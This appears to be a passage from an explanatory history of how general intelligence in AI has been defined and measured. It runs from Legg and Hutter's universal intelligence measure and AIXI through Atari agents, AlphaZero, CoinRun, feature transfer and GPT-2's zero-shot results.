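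Suppose the rule is "always press left". The machine assigns a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once it presses right. While AIXI keeps pressing left, its observations fit this environment exactly as well as they fit a normal one, so the probability it assigns to the punishing environment never falls. In the proof, that probability stays at 1/(1 + ε), where ε is any small number the machine's designer chooses. With ε = 0.01, it is about 99 percent. Even if pressing right would give the maximum reward of 1 in a normal environment, AIXI's expected reward from trying it is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left for an expected reward of 0.02 and never finds out that pressing right was safe.

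This cannot happen to a system that only predicts. It sees the next item in a sequence whether or not its forecast was right, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter mention that extra exploration can reduce the problem, but they found no way to fix the ranking. With a suitable choice of machine for the measurement, AIXI built for a different machine scores close to the minimum, and any computable rule of behaviour can score close to the maximum. They concluded that Υ is "entirely subjective".

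Their machine is plainly contrived, and nobody would choose it to measure intelligence, but it is much harder to say which machines are natural. One could accept only machines for which a short translator exists on some standard computer, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, someone then has to choose the standard computer. The rankings may well be fairly stable across ordinary programming languages, but no theorem guarantees it. The formula still depends on human judgement about which environments matter most. That judgement is hidden in the choice of machine, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues made theirs openly when they gave ten points to each of ten abilities.

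### Why nobody can calculate the score

K is also uncomputable. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require checking all shorter programs, but some of these run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Nobody can therefore calculate Υ exactly or build AIXI. Even if K were known, considering every possible future would take far too much computation.

Legg and Hutter replied that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they instead defined it as one that passes a list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. By the same reasoning, a fixed set of tasks would be a poor definition of intelligence, though it might give a useful estimate of it.

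José Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test that people could take. His C-test, from the late 1990s, grades letter puzzles using a computable substitute for K that also accounts for running time. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because two series alternate, one going forwards by twos and the other backwards by ones. People's results looked reasonable, but the test measured prediction and not action.

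In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to include action. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that each of several learning agents earned. This method produced a usable ranking of simple agents and made the choice of reference machine explicit, since the scores were relative to that one language.

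### The no-free-lunch objection

Other critics argued that no agent could be universally intelligent, whatever the reference machine. They relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely.

For example, suppose the sky is either blue or green each day, and a forecaster sees two days and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "same as yesterday" is right for four of them: blue-blue-blue, green-blue-blue, blue-green-green and green-green-green. "Different from yesterday" is right for the other four. If all eight are equally likely, each rule has a 50% chance of being right, and so does any other method. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*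 that, under this assumption, green would be just as likely as blue tomorrow even after a thousand years of blue skies.

The usual reply is that real problems are not all equally likely. Legg and Hutter observed that the theorem does not apply to Υ because Υ does not weight environments equally. If the two unchanging skies in the example each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six sequences share the remaining half, "same as yesterday" is right two-thirds of the time. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) argues that giving every sequence an equal chance amounts to assuming noise, because the vast majority of possible functions are nearly random. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter add that if the theorem described our world, learning in general would be futile, which contradicts experience.

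The reply succeeds against the claim that general learning is impossible, but it doesn't establish that program length is the right measure of what is likely. The economists' critique *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. AIXI's success also doesn't show how well a machine with limited computing power could do. Legg and Hutter allowed that some other theorem might limit the scores of agents that can run on a computer, though they knew of none. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues, still used the no-free-lunch theorem against Legg and Hutter's definition.

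### Wang's limited resources

Since 1995, Wang had defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, which made limited computing power part of the definition. On this view, a general system has finite memory, must respond in time, and can receive a problem of any kind at any moment. It must be able to attempt any problem it can represent, though it does not have to solve every one. NARS, Wang's reasoning system, judges statements by the evidence it has so far and divides its limited time among its tasks according to their priority.

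Legg and Hutter thought resource limits were either unnecessary or wrong in a definition of intelligence. They argued that if every possible machine has such limits, the definition need not mention them, and if some new kind of computer had none, it would be odd to call it unintelligent for that reason when it was immensely capable. Nor would a rat with human abilities be considered more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They agreed that efficiency was an important aim for engineers, but did not consider it part of intelligence.

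The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but Wang did not propose that. His point concerns the kind of problem an intelligent system has to solve. With unlimited time, a chess program could search every line of play to the end and would not have to judge which moves deserved attention. AIXI likewise never has to decide what to ignore. A real system has to do this constantly, and whether it can depends largely on its representation. AIXI could work from an unprocessed record of everything it had observed, but a machine with an ordinary computer needs an encoding that makes the relevant facts easy to find.

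### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI researchers, proposed replacing Turing's test of conversation with an "employment test", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction *What is AGI?* describes in detail. Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He then required only the ability to automate those jobs, partly because many current jobs will disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips did.

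MIRI suggested making the test concrete with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. Probably no living person could pass them all, so the standard is above any individual's abilities. The test is far easier to understand than Υ and does not involve an arbitrary choice of computer, but it depends on what people pay for, which varies by decade and country.

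Nilsson wanted to pass the employment test with a single educable system that had extensive built-in abilities and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A thousand separate programs, one for each job, could also pass. The test therefore measured whether goals were achieved, while his preferred way of passing it relied on learning that one system could reuse.

### Separating generality from capability

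Υ and the employment test both combine how many things a system can do with how well it does them. In 2010, Goertzel proposed a formal way to separate breadth from performance. Hernández-Orallo presented another in *I.G.* (2018) and published a fuller version with colleagues in 2021.

Hernández-Orallo's measure, like the later one by Dhar and colleagues, depends on how an agent's success falls as tasks get harder. The variation in an agent's scores alone would not be enough, because an agent might fail a task only because it is much harder than the rest. He therefore calls an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

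Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ. Let m be the area under the curve of h · ψ(h), which gives more weight to successes on hard tasks. Then

spread = √(2m − Ψ²), and generality = 1 / spread.

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 4 has Ψ = 4 and m = 8. Its spread is √(16 − 16) = 0, so its generality is infinite. A second agent solves half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 8. It also has Ψ = 4, but its m is 16, which gives a spread of 4 and a generality of 1/4. The two agents are equally capable, but the second is less general because it fails some easy tasks. An agent that solved every task up to difficulty 8 would be twice as capable as either and as general as the first.

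When the 2021 version applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, capability and generality did not always match in individual cases, and some very specialised agents scored high on capability. Researchers can use the measure to find gaps without first sorting the tasks into subjects, though the tasks must include some from the neglected area. They also need a scale of difficulty. If they rate the tasks differently, the same successes and failures can produce a different generality score, so here too the result depends on a choice made before any measurement.

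### What the formula leaves out

Υ contains no term for how an agent represents anything, so an agent with a compact model of the world scores no higher than one with a table as vast as Block's if both behave the same way. The learner that keeps statistics on its last two steps outscores the one with a one-step memory only because its table is bigger. If each step has a hundred possible combinations of observation, action and reward, the table grows from a hundred entries to ten thousand.

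The formula also has no separate term for transfer. The agent starts afresh in each environment, so what it learns in one cannot help it in another. Some single environments contain a series of related games, and an agent that carries knowledge from one game to the next will earn more reward there. But the formula counts only the additional reward, and a faster learner with no shared encoding could earn just as much.

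In 1998 David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a machine taking the Turing test should also have a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out a giant table of replies. Legg and Hutter rejected internal requirements like this as part of a definition, but their theory also gave researchers a reason to study compression. A system that can predict what comes next in a text can store the text in fewer bits. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, reasoning that compressing it very well would require a good model of the language and of much of the world it describes. The best programs at the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed roughly 1. Hutter and Legg doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI.

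They put more emphasis on agents that learn by acting, and the formula encouraged researchers to try one such agent in many environments. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a review of the research that followed from AIXI, covers both theory and attempts to approximate AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a scaled-down AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. Without being told the rules, it learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. However, it learned each game from scratch, and in Pac-Man it received a short code that the researchers had designed to represent nearby walls, ghosts and food. By then Legg had co-founded DeepMind, whose researchers would soon give a learning agent the pixels on the screen instead of such a code.

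## One algorithm for many games, one set of features for many tasks, 2012–2019

DeepMind tried its agent on the Atari 2600, a home games console from the 1970s. The console's games range from boxing to car racing, but all give the player a screen, a joystick with one button and a score, so the same program can connect to any of them. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, including Legg, described one design that learned 49 of these games. They called creating a single algorithm with a wide range of abilities a central goal of general AI, and cited Legg and Hutter's definition.

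During the same years, researchers in computer vision and language worked towards something close to the representation-based definition. Like the game researchers, they used neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. The game researchers reused the learning algorithm but trained a new network for each game, whereas the vision researchers reused what a trained network had already learned.

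### The Atari agent

The agent, called a deep Q-network or DQN, receives the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Three layers scan them for visual patterns, and a fourth condenses the result into 512 numbers. For each available action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), the network then outputs a forecast of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Rewards count for one percent less with each step of delay, so a point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

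The agent acts at random at first. Later, it takes the action with the highest forecast nine times in ten and acts at random the rest of the time. The random actions let it discover things its forecasts have missed.

Nobody gives the agent correct forecasts to learn from, so it uses its own later ones:

target = reward received + 0.99 × highest forecast for the next screen.

Suppose the network forecasts 3 for moving left. The agent moves left and scores 1 point, and the highest forecast for any action on the new screen is 4. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, so training raises the forecast for moving left. Over many repetitions, a reward comes to affect the forecasts for the earlier actions that led to it.

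A network that learns from its own forecasts can easily become unstable. To prevent this, Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them, since consecutive frames are too alike. They also computed the training targets with an older copy of the network, which they replaced only at intervals. During training they counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores. As a result, training did not distinguish large gains from small ones.

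The agent played each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100, it scored above 75 in 29 of the 49 games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long sequence of correct moves before the first reward.

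The researchers trained a separate network for each game. They chose the settings using five of the games and kept them for the rest. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* stresses that the design worked "out of the box". The algorithm was therefore fairly general by the objective-based definition, although each trained network was narrow.

Each network did learn a representation. Mnih and colleagues found that the Space Invaders network gave similar encodings to some screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards. For example, the player's protective bunkers matter little near the end of a level, and at that stage they had little effect on the encoding. This abstraction is useful for Space Invaders, but the training did not favor abstractions that would also help in Boxing.

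In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games of a larger Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge. It too learned each game separately.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind followed the same pattern with board games. Its program AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and called the result AlphaZero.

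AlphaZero's network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move, along with a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program then searches possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and on those the program has seldom tried. The number of times it explores each move gives a new, usually better, set of move probabilities.

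AlphaZero starts by playing at random. Training moves the network's predicted game results towards the actual results, and its move probabilities towards those the search produces. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the fuller account in *Science*, reports training times of about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the training games. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91.2 percent of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero.

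Silver and colleagues used the same network design for all three games, even though it suited Go best. Go's rules are the same all over the board, whereas a chess pawn can move two squares only from its starting row. AlphaZero needed the rules of each game, and engineers had to encode the board and the legal moves. DeepMind's MuZero removed the need for the rules in 2019. Current versions of Stockfish, which also use a neural network, are much stronger than the one AlphaZero beat.

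Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the nine hours of training on chess did not shorten the thirteen days of training on Go. They still considered the result a step towards "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game", which describes the algorithm rather than the trained players.

Plaat's textbook on these methods, *Learning to Play* (2020), describes the history of game programs as progress from narrow AI towards "somewhat more general intelligence". By this standard AlphaZero was a clear advance on Deep Blue, because people had to supply much less knowledge about each game.

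### One agent for many games

Training one network on several games at once proved much harder. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained one DQN on three games, switching between them and giving each game its own small output section. The network reached 83.5 percent of the performance of three separately trained networks. With ten games, the shared network did no better than chance on most of them.

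Interference can arise because training on every game adjusts the same weights. A change that improves play in Pong may worsen it in another game, and the next round of training on that game then pushes the weights back. Rusu and colleagues also suspected that differing reward scales and the instability of learning from forecasts contributed to the problem.

Their solution was to train an expert for each game and then train one new network to copy the experts' choices. On ten games, the new network reached 89.3 percent of the experts' level overall, ranging from 32 percent in Space Invaders to 155 percent in Seaquest. It had 6.8 million weights, compared with about 17 million for the ten experts together. *Distral* (2017) used a related method, in which a shared policy learns what several tasks have in common and guides a specialist for each.

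The copied network met the objective-based definition better than any of its teachers, but its representation was not fully unified. When Rusu and colleagues plotted its encodings, screens from different games formed separate groups, even in the last shared layer. They observed that Atari screens differ from each other far more than photographs do, so the games have fewer visual features in common.

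In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) tested transfer more directly. They trained a network to copy experts on 13 games, then used its weights as the starting point for learning new games. After 2 million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network averaged 102 points, while a network with random starting weights averaged 5. One of the 13 games was Pong, which also involves hitting a ball with a paddle. In Robotank, a tank game seen from the driver's position, the pretrained network did worse, averaging 23 points after 10 million frames compared with 34 for the random start. None of the 13 games had a similar view, so the features it had learned may have hindered learning.

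*IMPALA* (2018) trained one set of weights on all 57 games in the larger collection. Its median score was 59.7 percent of the human level. Its mean was 176.9 percent, raised by very high scores in a few games. Experts with the same network design, each trained on a single game, had a mean of 957.6 percent.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) traced much of the problem to the size of the rewards. Training corrects a large error more strongly than a small one. The average total reward the network had to forecast rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. A 10 percent error in Crazy Climber was therefore far larger than the entire forecast in Bowling, so training concentrated on Crazy Climber. Counting every gain as +1 only partly solves this, because a game with frequent rewards still produces larger totals than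 one with rare rewards.

PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total rewards in each game, and trains the network to forecast

(total reward − μ) / σ.

Suppose totals in one game average 2,500 with a standard deviation of 500, and totals in another average 15 with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting each game's average and dividing by its standard deviation converts both a total of 3,000 in the first game and a total of 18 in the second to 1, so they have similar importance in training.

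The mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) change as the agent improves, which would alter the forecasts the network has already learned. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same time. If μ is 10 and σ is 5, an output of 1 means a forecast of 15. If they change to 12 and 6, the adjusted layer outputs 0.5 for the same screen, which still means 15.

With this change, the median score rose from 59.7 to 110.7 percent of the human level. When Hessel and colleagues used the games' original rewards, the median rose from 0.3 to 107.0 percent. An agent with a separate forecasting output for each game but no rescaling scored slightly lower than the original agent, so the extra outputs did not explain the gain. The agent did not need to be told which game it was playing.

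Incompatibility between the games therefore explained less of the earlier shared agents' failure than it had seemed to. However, PopArt's scores don't show that learning one game helped with another. The agent used 11.4 billion frames, the same total as 57 separate DQNs, and beat them with a newer algorithm and a larger network. A fair test of transfer would compare it with agents of the same design, each trained on a single game. Later agents covered a wider range of tasks. DeepMind's Gato (2022), for example, used one set of weights for 604 tasks and learned mainly by imitating specialist agents.

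### Agents that failed on new levels

Most researchers tested their agents on the same games and levels they had trained them on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI (2018), used separate levels for training and testing. It introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin on the right. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on a chosen number of them and test it on others of the same kind.

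The table gives the percentage of levels that agents completed, using a small network similar to DQN's and the deeper one from *IMPALA*.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.3 |

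An agent trained on 100 levels could complete almost all of them but failed a third of new levels with the same rules and goal. With so few levels, memorising where to jump earns as much reward as learning to judge a gap. The deeper network did no better than the shallower one when trained on 100 levels but much better when trained on 4,000, which suggests that it needed varied training to learn more general features.

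Cobbe and colleagues further reduced the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones by randomly altering the images and making some of the agent's actions random. The gap was harder to close in mazes. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those but only 87 percent of new ones, and the gap disappeared only with about 128,000 training mazes.

These results count against the Atari agents under the objective-based definition too, because a "wide range of environments" should include a new level of a familiar game. Even success on new levels can be misleading. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, and agents that had done well often ran past it to the right-hand wall, because they had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

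Researchers still use CoinRun. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on harder ones. Unlike the baselines, its method learned to represent newly introduced enemies.

### Reusing image features

In 2012 a neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Other researchers soon asked whether such a network had learned only those categories or something more useful.

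Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, used OverFeat, a network that other researchers had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They passed new images through it and recorded 4,096 numbers from one of its later layers. For each new task, they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In the earlier notation, the 4,096 numbers are φ(x) and the classifier is hₜ.

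They compared this method with systems that specialists had built for each task. For the last column, they also trained the classifier on cropped and rotated copies of the images. The scores are average precision for objects and accuracy for the other tasks, both as percentages.

| Task | Best specialised system in the comparison | Reused features | Reused features, extra image copies |
|---|---|---|---|
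| 20 kinds of object | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 species of bird | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

Some specialised systems had the advantage of extra information. The bird system also learned from labels marking parts of each bird's body, and the flower system from images with the background removed. Reused features did less well at finding pictures of the same sculpture, and all the tasks involved recognising things in images. Within that range, though, one representation served many tasks with little extra training, as the representation-based definition requires.

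Jason Yosinski and colleagues examined which parts of a network could be reused in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network, gave its remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. In some runs they froze the copied layers, and in others they let training adjust them.

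This let them measure generality. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) restates their definition, under which a layer is general to the extent that, after being trained on one task, it can be used for another.

The first two layers, which mostly detect edges and patches of colour, transferred with almost no loss. Freezing more layers reduced accuracy, both because later layers were better suited to the original categories and because copying only some of the layers separated ones that had adapted to each other during training. This separation also reduced accuracy when the researchers copied layers from B back into a network for B. When they let training adjust the copied layers, the new network did better than one trained on B from scratch, by about two percentage points if they had copied five or more layers.

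Adjusting copied weights in this way, called fine-tuning, became standard practice. Razavian and colleagues cite an object detection example in which reused features scored 46.2 without fine-tuning and 53.1 with it. In the following decade, models pretrained on far larger image collections, often without category labels, replaced ImageNet classifiers as the usual source of features.

### Word vectors

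In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google did something similar with words. They published word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. In one version, training adjusts a word's vector to better predict the words that appear nearby. "Coffee" and "tea" get similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. The training is self-supervised, so nobody has to label the text.

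The vectors also captured some relationships between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Mikolov and colleagues tested about 19,500 such analogies, including capital cities and the past tenses of verbs, and their best vectors got roughly 66 percent right. The test excluded the three words in each question as answers, which made it easier, because the vector closest to the result in the "queen" example is often that of "king" itself.

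The usefulness of word vectors in other tasks is better evidence of their generality. In 2014 Yoon Kim took vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news, kept them fixed, and trained a small network to use them for each of seven sentence-classification tasks. In judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive, the network was right 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent when it learned its own vectors from the reviews. Kim's models, some of which also fine-tuned the vectors, beat the best earlier results on four of the seven tasks.

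Each word had only one vector, however, so "bank" was represented the same way whether it meant the side of a river or a lender. From 2018, pretrained language models replaced these fixed vectors with encodings that depend on the whole sentence.

### Why sharing a representation saves examples

Jonathan Baxter's *Learning Internal Representations* (1995) had already explained why this kind of reuse should work. It considers a system that learns to recognise the handwritten digit 1. The best encoding for this task gives "yes" for every 1 and "no" for everything else. With that encoding, the system needs only one example of each kind, but the encoding is useless for recognising a 2. A single task therefore doesn't contain enough information to identify an encoding that will suit others.

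Baxter divided learning into choosing an encoding from a large set of possibilities and choosing a small add-on for each task. When n tasks share an encoding, the number of examples needed per task grows roughly as

a + b/n.

Here a reflects the number of add-ons the system chooses from, and b the number of encodings. Each task needs its own examples to select an add-on, but examples from all the tasks help to select the encoding, so each task has to supply only a share of the examples needed for that.

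Suppose a is 100 and b is 100,000. One task needs 100,100 examples, ten tasks need 10,100 each, and a thousand tasks need 200 each. The thousand tasks need 200,000 examples in total, whereas learning them separately would take more than 100 million. Adding more tasks after that reduces the number of examples per task only a little, because each task still needs 100 for its own add-on.

The saving depends on the tasks being related, in the sense that at least one available encoding works well for all of them. The formula gives only how many examples are enough for training performance to reliably predict performance on new examples. If the tasks have nothing in common, a system with a shared encoding will do badly on both the training examples and the new ones.

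Baxter also considered new tasks from the same source as the earlier ones. Once the system has learned enough tasks, a new one needs only about *a* examples, or 100 in this case. But the number of earlier tasks required for that guarantee grows in proportion to *b*, so it could be around 100,000 here. In practice, a thousand tasks were enough to produce features that worked for birds and indoor scenes, if each ImageNet category counts as a task.

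The result also helps to explain the Atari experiments. A DQN trained on one game is like the system that only has to recognise a 1. Training on many games adds the missing variety, but it reduces the number of examples needed only if the games have enough in common, as Pong and Breakout do.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that advanced AI would be a single general agent, partly because trained systems were narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how people develop AI. Researchers choose a task, train a system for it, test the system and put it to use. The result is a service, such as document translation or circuit design, that does a limited job with limited resources.

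Drexler argued that AI could gradually take over this development work, since it also consists of tasks. The available services would then include one that develops new services. Together, these services could do anything people wanted, including tasks nobody had anticipated, without any single system that had broad abilities and long-term goals of its own. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

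AlphaZero illustrates the distinction behind Drexler's argument, between a learning algorithm and the narrow program it produces. He thought the ability to learn and the ability to perform could remain separate even at a superhuman level. His proposal also improves on the switchboard of a thousand specialist programs, because a collection that can build a specialist it lacks would be general by the objective-based definition, even if its parts shared no representation.

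The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied the same year that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts. His example was writing his comments on Drexler's report, which required him to keep an overall impression of its argument in mind. A service that chose the words and another that checked the logic would each need much of the same understanding. Ngo's objection is strongest for work such as running a company, where one decision can depend on almost anything else the company is doing.

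Baxter's formula suggests a further difficulty. Each service that learns its own encoding needs the full b examples, so developers have a strong reason to share an encoding wherever tasks are related. Drexler's proposal allows for this, since he accepted that services could draw on broad knowledge of the world. But the separately trained systems of the 2010s were a poor guide to how developers would build such services. Within a few years, companies were building translation, programming and customer service tools on the same few pretrained language models.

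## Language models that do many tasks from one training objective, 2018–2022

In 2018 engineers still trained a separate program for each task, such as classifying reviews or answering questions, but more and more of them started from the same pretrained networks. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both released that year, learned from unlabelled text before engineers fine-tuned them on labelled examples. Both used the transformer, a 2017 network design in which the encoding of each word draws on other words in the text. By 2020 OpenAI had found that a much larger transformer, trained only to predict the next word, could often translate, answer questions and do simple sums without fine-tuning.

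People could usually predict what a game-playing agent would be able to do from its training objective. For example, a network trained on Breakout could play Breakout. A language model's objective was just as specific, but nobody could predict the model's abilities from it.

### What predicting the next word requires

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. For a text of N words, the quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

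L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

where p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word after processing the earlier ones. A word with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 costs three. (Real models use word fragments as well as whole words, and usually natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) The loss is also the number of bits per word that a compressor using the model would need, so Hutter's compression prize posed much the same problem.

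The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how different kinds of knowledge reduce the loss.

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it | Probability before and after learning it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | The verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet" | 1/16, then 1/4 | 4, then 2 |
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | A fact | 1/8, then 1/2 | 3, then 1 |
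| 48 plus 76 makes | 124 | Addition | 1/900, then 1/2 | 9.8, then 1 |

In the last row, a model that has learned only to expect a three-digit number has to divide its probability among 900 possibilities. The formula contains no term for grammar, geography or arithmetic, but learning each of them lowers the loss because it makes some words easier to predict.

Different skills lower a language model's loss by different amounts. If learning subject-verb agreement saves two bits on one word in twenty, it reduces the average loss by 0.1 bits per word. If a sum appears once in a million words, learning to add saves less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per word. A small model therefore gains much more from learning grammar, and arithmetic may appear only in a model with spare capacity. The objective also rewards predicting what people write, even when it is false. If most web pages gave Australia's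 capital as Sydney, a model would get the lowest loss by predicting "Sydney".

### GPT-2's tests without task-specific training

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2, that machine learning had produced "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They suspected that the cause was training on one task with one kind of data. Training on many tasks was the obvious remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts in language had used only 10 and 17 dataset-objective pairs. Each pair counts as a single example for a system meant to learn how to handle new tasks, and such systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples. Baxter's analysis raises a similar concern, because his guarantee for new tasks requires a great many earlier ones, and building that many datasets by hand was impractical.

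Radford and colleagues thought that the web already contained examples of many tasks. A general system's output has to depend on the task as well as the input, which they wrote as p(output | input, task). Other researchers had built the task into the network or the training method, but it can also be stated in text. For example, an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation, is a text that a language model can learn to continue. Ordinary web pages contain looser versions, such as a news story that quotes a politician in French and then gives the English. Since the correct translation is part of the text, a model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would also predict the translation as well as possible. Whether training could get close to this was a practical question.

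The researchers collected about eight million documents from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. They removed Wikipedia because many tests use it. GPT-2, the largest of their four models, had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as "trained simply to predict the next word". The researchers then tested it without changing any weights, which they called zero-shot.

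| Task | What the model received | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and "A:" | 55 | 89 for people |
| Summarising a news story | The story and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| Translating French into English | Example pairs, then a new sentence and an equals sign | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
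| Answering factual questions | Example questions and answers, then a new question | 4.1 percent | 30 to 50 percent for systems that also searched documents |

The first three scores measure the overlap between the model's words and those of human answers, summaries or translations. The passage test was the most impressive, because GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had learned from more than 127,000 questions and answers. Even there, it often answered a "who" question just by picking a name from the passage. The summaries were poor, but leaving out "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the phrase affected which task the model performed. The translation result surprised the researchers because they had filtered out non-English pages, leaving about ten megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than similar projects used.

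Radford and colleagues considered GPT-2 far from usable for such tasks. Its scores are now of historical interest only, but they mattered at the time because they were above zero on tasks nobody had trained the model for and generally rose with model size.

### Why prediction helps with other tasks

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proved that a language model's usefulness for one class of downstream tasks is not accidental.

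They started from the task of deciding whether a film review is positive. Add the words "This movie is" to the end of the review and look at the model's probabilities for the next word. If "good" gets 0.06 and "boring" gets 0.02, the review is probably positive. This amounts to using a linear classifier on the probabilities, with a weight of +1 for "good", −1 for "boring" and 0 for every other word. Saunshi and colleagues call a task "natural" if some set of weights of limited size would solve it well using the true next-word probabilities. For a natural task, they proved that

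task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ | The loss that would remain even with the true next-word probabilities |
| B | The largest weight allowed for any word |
| ε | How far the model's prediction loss is above the lowest possible, using natural logarithms |
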